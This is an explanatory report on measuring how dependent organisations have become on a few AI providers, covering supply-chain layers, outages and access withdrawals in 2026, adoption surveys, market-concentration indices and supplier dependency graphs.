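# Measuring how dependent society has become on a few AI systems

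## What it means to depend on an AI system

Businesses, public bodies and private individuals now do a good deal of their work through AI models that they neither own nor run. Usually, one company, the provider, runs a model on its own or rented computers and sells access to it over the internet. Customers then build the model into their own work, such as answering letters, writing software or sorting medical records. Most of these models are foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that support many different products. A handful of companies make the leading ones, and these companies share many of their suppliers. Researchers who study power grids, banks and industrial accidents have long examined what happens when many activities rely on a few shared resources, and their methods apply to AI with some adjustment. These methods all start from a notion of dependence, which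 is easily confused with heavy use.

### From the chip factory to the public

*Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides AI supply into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models, and the applications people use. Training data matters mainly while a provider is building a model. For someone worried about losing a working service, two layers below these five matter more: the organisation that uses the application and the public it serves.

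Suppose a resident writes to a town council about a housing benefit. A clerk opens the letter in a program that a small software firm sells. The program sends the text to a model provider. The model runs in a data centre that may well belong to a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. It runs on chips that Nvidia or AMD designed and a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan made. The council has a contract only with the software firm. The resident has no contract with any of these companies and may not know that an AI model read the letter.

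Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another when it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They prefer the term network to chain, because one company often fills several roles and users' data flows back upstream to improve the models. According to Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, the big listed American AI firms each worked in about two of the supply chain's five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four, while chipmakers such as TSMC and SK Hynix have stayed specialised. When one company supplies both a model and the cloud service it runs on, a single failure can make both unavailable.

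The layers also differ in how soon their loss affects the clerk. If the data centre fails, the program stops within seconds, but if a chip factory fails, the clerk notices nothing that day because the chips already in the data centre keep working. The shortage appears later, when the data centre needs more capacity and can't add it.

### Use, dependence, concentration and coupling

Use is the amount of work that passes through an AI system, which is fairly easy to count because providers bill for it. Dependence is how much of a function an organisation loses, and for how long, when the system becomes unavailable and the organisation has switched to whatever substitutes it has. An organisation that uses a system heavily may not depend on it at all if it has a good substitute, while one that uses a system rarely may lose a whole function without it.

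In an invented example, a hospital and a marketing firm each send the same model 1,200 requests a day. The hospital receives 50 test results an hour around the clock, one of them urgent, and uses the model to sort them so that a doctor sees the urgent one at once. The marketing firm uses the model to draft advertisements. The two customers look identical on the provider's invoices. But if the model goes down for eight hours, the hospital receives 400 results without the model to sort them, and eight of those are urgent.

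The marketing firm's copywriters manage a fifth of their normal output by hand, so the firm loses 80% of eight hours' work, or 6.4 hours of output. The campaign is not due until next week, so the staff catch up by working late for a few evenings, and the client never notices.

At the hospital, nurses read results in order of arrival at 35 an hour, 70% of the normal rate. The hospital loses 2.4 hours of output, well under half of what the marketing firm lost. But the backlog grows by 15 results an hour, and urgent results wait in it with the rest. A result that arrives 5.6 hours into the outage has 84 others ahead of it and waits 2.4 hours, until the model comes back and, we assume, clears the queue at once. Urgent results wait 1.2 hours on average, and overtime the following week can't undo that delay.

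If staff can handle a fraction $q$ of the normal load, $u$ urgent results arrive each hour and the outage lasts $T$ hours, then the urgent results together wait

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u\,(1-q)\,T^2$$

hours. For the eight-hour outage $W$ is 9.6 hours. For a 24-hour outage it is 86.4, so an outage three times as long produces nine times the waiting. The formula also shows what the hospital could do about it. Enough trained staff to raise $q$ from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut the waiting by two thirds, and the hospital would still be sending the model 1,200 requests a day. Its use would not have changed at all.

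Concentration, the degree to which a few suppliers hold the whole supply, is different from dependence. If one company wrote every advertisement in a country, the country would hardly be affected if that company stopped work for a day. Having many suppliers also does not guarantee that customers can switch between them. Gambacorta and Shreeti put the number of foundation models on the market in 2025 at over 300, but judged that four firms (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta) dominated. In cloud computing, they point to fees for moving data out and restrictions in proprietary software as obstacles to switching. The usual index of concentration, the sum of squared market shares, does not measure these obstacles.

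Coupling is how directly and quickly the state of one system changes the state of another. The hospital's urgent results are more closely coupled to the model than the marketing campaign is. Infrastructure researchers have one set of terms for what such a link consists of and another for how much slack it has.

### Four kinds of link

The first vocabulary comes from a 2001 article by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly. In its definitions, quoted by Petit and Lewis (2015) of Argonne National Laboratory, a dependency is a link through which the state of one infrastructure influences or relies on the state of another, and an interdependency is such a link running in both directions. Most AI cases are one-way dependencies. For example, a data centre depends on the electricity grid. This becomes an interdependency if the grid's operator comes to rely on a model in that data centre to run the grid.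 A blackout could then disable a tool the operator needs to restore power.

Rinaldi and colleagues distinguished physical, cyber, geographic and logical interdependency, in definitions reproduced by Penn State World Campus. Their example of a physical link, which carries goods, is a railway and a coal-fired power station that each supply something the other needs. AI has physical links far up its supply chain. Takshashila Institution's *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (2026) describes how the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies of energy, helium and bromine, with short-term effects on the production of advanced chips and memory in Korea and Taiwan.

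A cyber link carries information, such as the link between a railway and the computers that manage its wagons. The council clerk's program has a cyber link to its model provider. A routing error on 3 September 2026 kept some users from reaching OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for about 34 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Those users would have lost access even if the model itself was working.

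Systems can be linked geographically without exchanging anything. Rinaldi and colleagues describe a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge. Neither affects the other, but damage to the bridge can cut both. A large data centre creates the same kind of link when several companies run their models in it. Xinhua reported that on that same September morning SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, had an outage at its compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". If the trouble began in a shared power supply, the link was also physical, as Rinaldi and colleagues allow their classes to overlap.

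Logical interdependency covers whatever the other classes leave out. In the original example, petrol gets cheap, holidaymakers take to the roads and traffic jams follow, all through human decisions. The clearest AI case came in June 2026. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both worldwide, although no machine had broken. The class is somewhat mixed, since it groups a deliberate government order, which a company can try to get changed by appealing to the government, with the uncoordinated choices of many drivers, where there is no one to appeal to.

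### Tight and loose coupling

The second vocabulary comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a tightly coupled system as one in which work cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and supplies and staff have little slack. The only spare capacity is what designers built in. A loosely coupled system leaves room to improvise, as when someone finds a substitute for an absent university lecturer.

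Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity, the tendency of parts to interact in ways that nobody foresaw. A dam, for example, is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow worried about systems that were both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted, though the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The staff could not tell what was going on because the system was so complex, and tight coupling lets that kind of trouble spread.

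AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, says in its summary of Perrow's book that many health care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled. A whole hospital is too large a unit for assessing coupling to an AI model, because it may use the same model to sort test results and to draft letters to donors, and only the sorting is tightly coupled to the model. Coupling can also change over time. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once new separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. A hospital that dismisses the nurses who could read results by hand becomes more tightly coupled to the model, even if it sends the model no more requests than before.

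Perrow's larger thesis, that complex and tightly coupled systems will eventually have a serious accident whatever their operators do, is controversial. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that training and learning from experience can prevent such accidents. The distinction between tight and loose coupling can be used without settling this dispute. However, Perrow's scheme is a checklist, and where a system falls on it is a matter of judgement. Measuring coupling requires times and probabilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, later refined the theory by arguing that redundant parts and safety devices may do more harm than good. This bears directly on AI, because failover, the automatic switch to a second supplier when the first stops working, is a form of redundancy and can fail in ways of its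 own.

### How an AI supply fails

The most familiar failure is an outage. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. They recovered over the next several hours, and no common cause has been publicly confirmed. Customers can at least tell when a service has stopped, and the provider wants it restored as much as they do.

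When somebody withdraws access to a model, the model may be working perfectly and engineers may have no way to restore access. *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (Irish Times, 2026) appeared on 13 June, and *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company planned to start restoring access on 1 July. The interruption therefore lasted about two and a half weeks, whereas the September outages lasted hours. Providers can also withdraw access for commercial reasons. *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) reported that in late August 2026 OpenAI was planning to cut off Cursor, a coding tool, on 12 November because of its acquisition by SpaceXAI. Cursor had about eleven weeks to prepare, while Anthropic's customers had almost no notice. For a tightly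 coupled function, the amount of notice may matter more than the length of the interruption.

A model can also keep running and remain available but make the same error everywhere it is used, and a backup model that shares the error does not help. Imagine ten lenders, each of which misjudges a certain kind of loan with probability 2%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten misjudge it together is 0.02 to the tenth power, which is effectively zero. If all ten use the same model, it is 2%. The average number of mistaken lenders is 0.2 in both cases, so checking lenders one at a time would not reveal the difference. Gambacorta and Shreeti raise this concern about finance, where reliance on the same data and models could make firms move as a herd in a period of stress.

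A model's quality can change without notice while its name stays the same. An announced change shows how this might happen. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* that the two models returned with a new classifier, a filter that blocks attempts to exploit software. Such a filter could also block a security firm's legitimate work if it resembles an attack, but the firm would at least know where to look for the cause. After an unannounced change, customers get no error message and don't know when the damage began. They find out by giving the model the same test questions every month or by noticing the consequences.

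### What there is to measure

Measuring these failures requires several quantities. Analysts need to know how much work runs on AI and what share of it each supplier carries at every layer, since many applications may run on very few cloud providers. They also need to know which suppliers a given service depends on, how readily a failure spreads from one organisation to the next, and how much output each sector then loses. To assess backups, they need to know how often rival services are down in the same hour and how often different models give the same wrong answer. For every important function, they need to compare time to survive, which is how long the function can continue acceptably without its supplier, with time to recover, which is how long repair or replacement takes.

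A single index of dependence would have to assume how likely each kind of failure is, because which of two countries is more fragile can depend on which failure occurs. In a hypothetical country A, one provider serves everyone, and every customer can manage for a week without it. In country B, five providers have equal shares but all rent the same cloud, and their customers can manage for an hour. The sum of squared shares is 1 for A and 0.2 for B, so A looks five times as concentrated. Yet an eight-hour failure of B's cloud would stop everything in B, while an eight-hour failure of A's provider would do little harm. If a government instead shut down one provider in each country for two and a half weeks, A would be in serious difficulty from the second week on. In B, four fifths of customers would carry on as before, and the rest could move to another provider if they could switch within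 the hour and the other four had room for them.

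## How much activity runs on AI, and through how many suppliers

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Most of the gap comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use.

### Counting users

The lowest estimate comes from the US Census Bureau, which sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks asking whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), published by the bureau, reports that between 17% and 20% answered yes from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that by early October the overall share was 24.6%, and the share in health care and social assistance was 27.6%.

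The Bureau counts each business equally, whatever its size, but large firms are much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. It also found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions.

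The wording of the question also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. When it broadened the question, measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, following an executive order, it changed the question again and now asks businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI". Nobody yet knows whether that will produce another jump.

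Ramp, which handles corporate spending, measures AI adoption by its customers' payments, which are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's business customers paid for an AI product in October 2026. However, these customers are not a random sample of American firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's figures also miss free tools, AI features inside other software, and how intensively anyone uses AI.

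The estimate of nearly nine in ten comes from a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that more than a third of them work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A firm can therefore report using AI and still lose very little if the AI disappears.

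Other researchers survey workers. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the Census figures with one such source, the Real-Time Population Survey. Workers can report using a chatbot that their employer doesn't know about, but they are less likely to report a model built into a program they use every day, because they may not know it is there.

### Counting work

Providers usually bill by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They now account for 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Their traffic has grown 37-fold since early February, while traffic from people has grown fivefold. Dependence may have grown much more slowly, since an agent that reads the same long file ten times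 uses ten times the tokens and may produce the same result.

A few customers also account for most of the volume. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, most of them venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month, compared with $10,200 for the median firm in the top 1%. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Total spending therefore mostly measures how much software companies pay for help with programming.

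AI labs also publish the share of their own code that their models write, but measuring dependence requires knowing how much the engineers would have produced without the models. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, came closer to measuring this. They used Microsoft's internal logs for tens of thousands of engineers to identify those who had access to a tool but didn't use it, which is rarely possible with surveys. They estimated that engineers who adopted the tools merged about 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into a project) than they would have otherwise. On that estimate, these engineers would merge about 19% fewer pull requests (0.24/1.24) if they lost the tools, even if the tools had typed nearly all of their code.

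That 19% is a rough estimate, because a merged pull request is only a proxy for useful work and Microsoft's engineers had other AI tools throughout. It also holds only if the engineers could return to their old pace without the agent, which becomes less certain the longer they work with one.

### Why adoption figures miss critical functions

An adoption rate counts every employer equally. In a town where 100 of 400 employers use AI, the rate rises from 25% to 25.25% whether the next adopter is the ambulance dispatch centre or a hairdresser. Weighting by employees, tokens or dollars would not help much, because a dispatch centre may have thirty staff and send the model short messages. The rate also leaves out indirect reliance. A care home that uses no AI may still be unable to pay its staff if its payroll company depends on a model and the model fails.

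To measure the share of critical functions that run on AI, someone would have to list those functions, find out which of them use a model, including models inside purchased software, and then find out how well each function works with the model switched off. None of the indicators above covers that last step.

### From market shares to equivalent suppliers

The amount of work that runs on AI also leaves open how many suppliers carry it. For that, economists use the sum of squared market shares, which they call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. If supplier $i$ has a share $s_i$ of the market, the index is

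$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

The index $H$ equals the probability that two dollars picked at random from all spending went to the same supplier. With $n$ equal suppliers, $H$ is $1/n$, so for any set of shares, $1/H$ gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same index. American competition authorities calculate the index from percentage shares, which multiplies it by 10,000. Since 2023 they have called a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, down from 2,500.

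If four providers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, $H$ is $0.16+0.09+0.04+0.01 = 0.30$, equivalent to about 3.3 equal suppliers. If the providers with 40% and 20% run on the same cloud and the other two each run on a separate one, the clouds' shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. $H$ for the clouds is then 0.46, equivalent to about 2.2 equal suppliers. Combining shares $a$ and $b$ adds $2ab$ to the index, so a shared cloud raises it most when large providers share it.

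### Who holds the market

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 400 American decision-makers in September 2026. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on models through an API, the connection by which one program calls another, while OpenAI receives 31% and Google 9%. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies in January. Its report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. The surveys' different dates don't fully explain the disagreement, because Menlo already had Anthropic ahead in November 2025. The two firms questioned different companies and may not have counted the same spending. The size of the market is also uncertain. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* finds that four widely cited figures for 2025 differ by a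 factor of 40.

Shares of users are different again. Among Ramp's customers, 44.8% paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Since only 56.8% paid any AI supplier, at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is half of the paying businesses. This overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either supplier's model could take over the other's work. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on a survey that asked companies which platform they mainly build their agents on. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic. A company may find it much harder to replace the platform that coordinates its agents than a model it uses occasionally.

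The market looks fragmented when measured by tokens. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) reports that the largest provider on OpenRouter has a 19% share. It also calculates a concentration index for cloud computing, where three companies hold 63% of the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The paper calls the market at the latest figure moderately concentrated, which is correct only under the old threshold for high concentration.

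| Measure | $H$ | Equal suppliers, $1/H$ |
|---|---|---|
| US enterprise API spending, 2026 (from Menlo Ventures' shares) | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Services that run language models, early 2026 (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| Cloud computing (*Artificial Intelligence*) | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (*Artificial Intelligence*) | 0.12 | 8.7 |
| Organisations producing frontier models, 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*) | 0.05 | 20 |
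| Business relationships in the AI-model network (Cen and colleagues) | 0.04 | 27.6 |

The lower rows are a poor guide to what would happen if a supplier failed. A tally of models produced counts an unused model as much as a widely used one. Cen and colleagues likewise count relationships without regard to their size, and note that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The OpenRouter figure does reflect use, but the platform's customers are unusual. By 1 November 2026, Chinese models had carried more tokens there than American ones for 27 weeks in a row (吕, 2026, *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*). The first row is probably the closest to American enterprises' actual exposure, though it gives the most weight to the biggest spenders.

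### Where "80 to 90%" comes from

Several texts from 2026 put the share of the top three companies at 80 to 90%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, says that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. ThinkTech's *Vendor Concentration* estimates that the top three companies receive 90% of revenue from paid access to frontier models, and puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, at 2,900 to 3,100. ThinkTech's listed sources are a US government page on the HHI, a risk-management framework and the EU's AI Act, none of which measures shares of the AI market.

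Trout and colleagues' source is Menlo's report from the year before, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share of "enterprise LLM API usage" at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, for a total of 88%. A research firm asked 495 American decision-makers, all at companies already using AI, what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the scale of each application and compared them with published revenue where they could.

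The 88% figure estimates how American enterprises divide their spending on API access. It doesn't count deployments, so a thousand small programs on a cheap model may account for less of it than one busy coding tool. It also leaves out other countries and private users. The omission of private users matters because OpenAI has said only that more than half of its revenue comes from enterprises (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). Menlo's spending totals also exclude AI features built into existing software, which is how many office workers first use a model.

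The same three companies' combined share depends on what is measured. An earlier Menlo Ventures report (2025) measured production use instead of spending and put their share at 77%. By the 2026 edition's figures, they receive 95% of API spending and 69% of everything enterprises spend on deploying AI. Their closed models handle at most 81% of tokens, because open-weight models handle the other 19%.

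### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are ones whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's continuing permission. Their share of enterprise tokens on the data platform Databricks rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). Menlo's survey shows slower growth, from 11% to 19% over the year to September, and only a 4% share of spending.

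Price accounts for the difference between 19% and 4%. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo survey, gives average prices per million tokens of $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices the open models' share of spending is

$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.13}{0.19 \times 0.13 + 0.81 \times 0.70} \approx 0.04.$$

Enterprises could therefore move a fifth of their work to open models while a revenue-based index hardly changed. Their use of closed models still grew 12.1-fold in the year, compared with 22.5-fold for open models.

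Spending on open models is also concentrated. Moonshot's Kimi has 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. This gives an $H$ of 0.41, the same as for API spending as a whole, but the risk is different because downloaded copies of Kimi would keep working if Moonshot closed. Customers who rent Kimi from a hosting company would also be safe from Moonshot's closure, but not from an outage at the host. Many firms seem to need outside help of this kind, since 91% of the developers who further train models rely on outside partners to do it. For these firms, the number of hosts may matter more than the number of model makers, and none of these indices counts hosts.

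### Do fewer suppliers mean more risk?

If every supplier is down 1% of the time, a country with one supplier has the same expected loss as a country with ten suppliers that each serve a tenth of users and fail independently. On average, 1% of users are without service in both countries.

The chance of a very large outage is not the same. With one supplier, at least half of all users are down together 1% of the time. With ten, at least five suppliers have to be down at once, and the probability of that is

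$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{10-k} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about 2 in 100 million.

If each supplier is down with probability $p$, independently of the others, the fraction of users without service has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)H$, where $H$ is the HHI. Higher concentration therefore makes this fraction vary more without changing its average.

Wider swings do more harm if damage grows faster than the number of people affected, as it often does. If one hospital in ten loses its model, the other nine can take its urgent cases, but no hospital can do that if all ten lose theirs. If harm rises with the square of the fraction affected, expected harm is $p^2 + p(1-p)H$. That comes to 0.01 with one supplier and about 0.0011 with ten, a ninefold difference. Insurers have a similar worry. Trout and colleagues warn that losses under many policies could arrive together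 if the policyholders rely on the same few providers.

Having many suppliers also has a drawback. With ten, at least one is down 9.6% of the time. Customers who use only one supplier won't notice most of these outages, but an organisation whose work passes through all ten in turn will stop nearly ten times as often as it would with one.

The HHI is also a poor guide to the worst outages. Suppose again that each supplier is independently down 1% of the time, and count all the smaller providers in Menlo's figures as one. With the 2025 shares, two suppliers had to fail together to stop half of API spending, which had a chance of about 0.03%. With the 2026 shares, Anthropic's failure alone is enough, so the chance is 1%, the same as under a monopoly. This risk rose more than thirtyfold between the two years, though the HHI rose by less than half.

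Defenders of large suppliers can reply that big companies are more reliable because they can afford spare data centres and engineers on call at night. If the single supplier is down only 0.2% of the time while the ten small ones stay at 1%, its expected loss is five times lower, which may be enough reason to prefer it for functions that can wait. But an outage that hits at least half of users at once is still far more likely than with ten suppliers. If harm rises with the square of the share of users affected, the single supplier would have to be about nine times as reliable as each small one to match their expected harm.

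Faster repair may be a better argument for large providers than fewer failures. A provider that is down one per cent of the year is down for about 88 hours. At the hospital in the earlier example, where nurses take over the sorting, urgent results wait a total of about 115 hours if that downtime is split into ten equal outages, but only about 13 hours if it is split into 88 outages of an hour each. A large provider that always restored service within the hour could therefore serve this hospital better than a small one with the same yearly downtime but longer outages.

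Testing whether large AI providers are more reliable requires outage records. ThinkTech cites failures at Amazon Web Services in 2021 and 2023 that disrupted thousands of businesses at once. Those cases show that size does not prevent outages, but a fair comparison would also require data on how often smaller rivals failed over the same period. The figure of 2 in 100 million also assumes that the ten suppliers fail independently. If all ten rented the same cloud, and it was down for one hour in every thousand, the figure would rise to at least 0.1%.

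## Mapping the chain of suppliers behind an AI service

Researchers draw a dependency graph to find out whether, for example, ten suppliers all rent the same cloud, which market shares don't show. Each organisation is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from each supplier to each of its customers. A supplier's descendants are all the organisations found by following the arrows onward from it, and its failure could affect any of them. Tracing the arrows backwards from a hospital identifies every organisation whose failure could affect the hospital.

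The nodes can also be products. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) mapped datasets, models and applications. In March 2023 its graph had 262 nodes from 63 organisations, joined by 356 links. Such a graph is more precise than one of companies. It can show that Microsoft's search engine Bing relied on OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas a graph of companies would have the same arrow from OpenAI to Microsoft whether one Microsoft product used GPT-4 or all of them did. But a graph of companies is easier to fill in, because news reports of a deal nearly always name the companies.

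### Which node matters most?

Suppose a chipmaker supplies a cloud company, which hosts two model providers, P and Q. P sells access to a software firm, and the software firm sells its program to a council, a clinic and a school. The council also buys access from P directly. Q's only customer is a newspaper. Five common measures give these results:

| Organisation | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | SpringRank | Descendants |
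|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 3.67 | 8 |
| Cloud company | 3 | 7 | 0.12 | 2.67 | 7 |
| Provider P | 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 1.67 | 4 |
| Provider Q | 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Software firm | 4 | 6 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Newspaper | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Council | 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| School | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Degree is the number of links a node has, and the software firm has the most. Betweenness is the number of pairs of other organisations whose shortest connecting path runs through the node. P has the highest betweenness because the chipmaker and the cloud company reach the software firm and its three customers only through P.

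PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, scores each node in a graph by the share of time a random wanderer would spend there. In the usual version, the wanderer follows a random arrow 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random node. If a node has no outgoing arrows, the wanderer always jumps. The newspaper ranks first because a wanderer who leaves Q along an arrow ends up there, although no other organisation depends on the newspaper. If the arrows ran from customers to suppliers, the chipmaker would rank first, so a PageRank score is hard to interpret without knowing which way the arrows run.

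SpringRank comes from De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*. It treats each arrow as a spring that is at rest when the supplier sits exactly one level above its customer. If $A_{ij}$ is the number of links from $i$ to $j$, the method finds the levels $s_i$ that minimise the total energy of the springs,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - 1)^2.$$

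In a simple chain, every spring can be at rest. Here the council is one step below P by one route and two steps below by the other, so no arrangement leaves them all at rest. The best compromise puts P 1.33 levels above the council, with the software firm halfway between them. Only the differences between levels matter, so the table sets the lowest level to zero. SpringRank also works when the chain contains a loop, such as when a cloud company hosts a model provider and buys the provider's models.

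None of these measures accounts for substitutes. The council, the clinic and the school are all descendants of the software firm, but if the firm failed, the council could perhaps do the same work through its direct access to P, while the clinic and the school would have no substitute.

### A map built from news reports

Cen and colleagues published a much larger graph, of real organisations, in November 2026. They started from 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They searched Google for each provider's name with words such as "partnership", "deal" and "investment", one month at a time, from November 2022 to October 2026. The searches produced more than 13,000 usable documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs.

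A language model read every document in two independent passes and listed each pair of organisations with a sentence about their relationship. It then labelled the type of relationship, its direction and whether it was established, proposed or over. The researchers removed individual people, rivalries and unclear cases, merged names such as DeepMind and Alphabet into Google, and dropped any organisation with fewer than three records. The filtered graph has 4,520 actors and 37,472 edges. Reports of the same relationship in one month count as one edge, but a report the next month adds another.

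To check the results, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen records with their sources. They confirmed 45, could not check four, and found one error, a completed investment that the model had labelled as proposed. One error in the 46 records they could check is a good result, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be about one in ten. The check covered the names, the type of relationship and its status, but not its direction, which determines who counts as whose descendant. It also could not detect relationships that the search had missed.

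### Who is central

The most useful ranking for studying failures covers only relationships in which one organisation supplies another. These are the six organisations with the most such links:

| Organisation | Links | Betweenness | PageRank | Reached within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 426 | 0.072 | 0.027 | 1,019 |
| Microsoft | 331 | 0.051 | 0.028 | 952 |
| OpenAI | 311 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 852 |
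| NVIDIA | 275 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 1,017 |
| Anthropic | 236 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 924 |
| Amazon | 198 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 1,018 |

Amazon has fewer than half as many links as Google but reaches only one fewer organisation within two steps. This is probably because the largest companies supply one another, so the second step from any of them leads to the others' customers. The companies would probably differ even less if the count included downstream organisations at any distance.

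Cen and colleagues also rank organisations on a wider set of relationships that includes partnerships, investments and hiring. Google again has the most links, with 1,345, followed by NVIDIA with 1,163, Microsoft with 1,031, OpenAI with 981 and Anthropic with 771. The arrows in this version are less consistent, because they run from supplier to buyer in a sale but from user to supplier when one company builds on another's product without a reported sale. Counts of descendants in the wider ranking therefore mix suppliers with customers.

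SpringRank gives a very different order. On supply relationships, the chip manufacturer TSMC ranks first (1.60), although it is not among the 15 organisations with the most links. The next five, Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom, also supply chips or computing. Buyers such as the US federal agencies (−0.70), the US military (−0.67) and Uber (−0.65) rank at the bottom. The score measures how far upstream an organisation is, so a small cloud company can rank high simply because it sells to AI firms and few reports mention its own suppliers.

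### How concentrated the links are

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues kept only established relationships between companies and computed each company's share of them. Besides the HHI, they reported the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all companies have the same number of relationships and approaches 1 when one company has nearly all of them.

| Type of relationship | Companies | Gini | Share of top 10% | HHI | Equal actors, 1/HHI |
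|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
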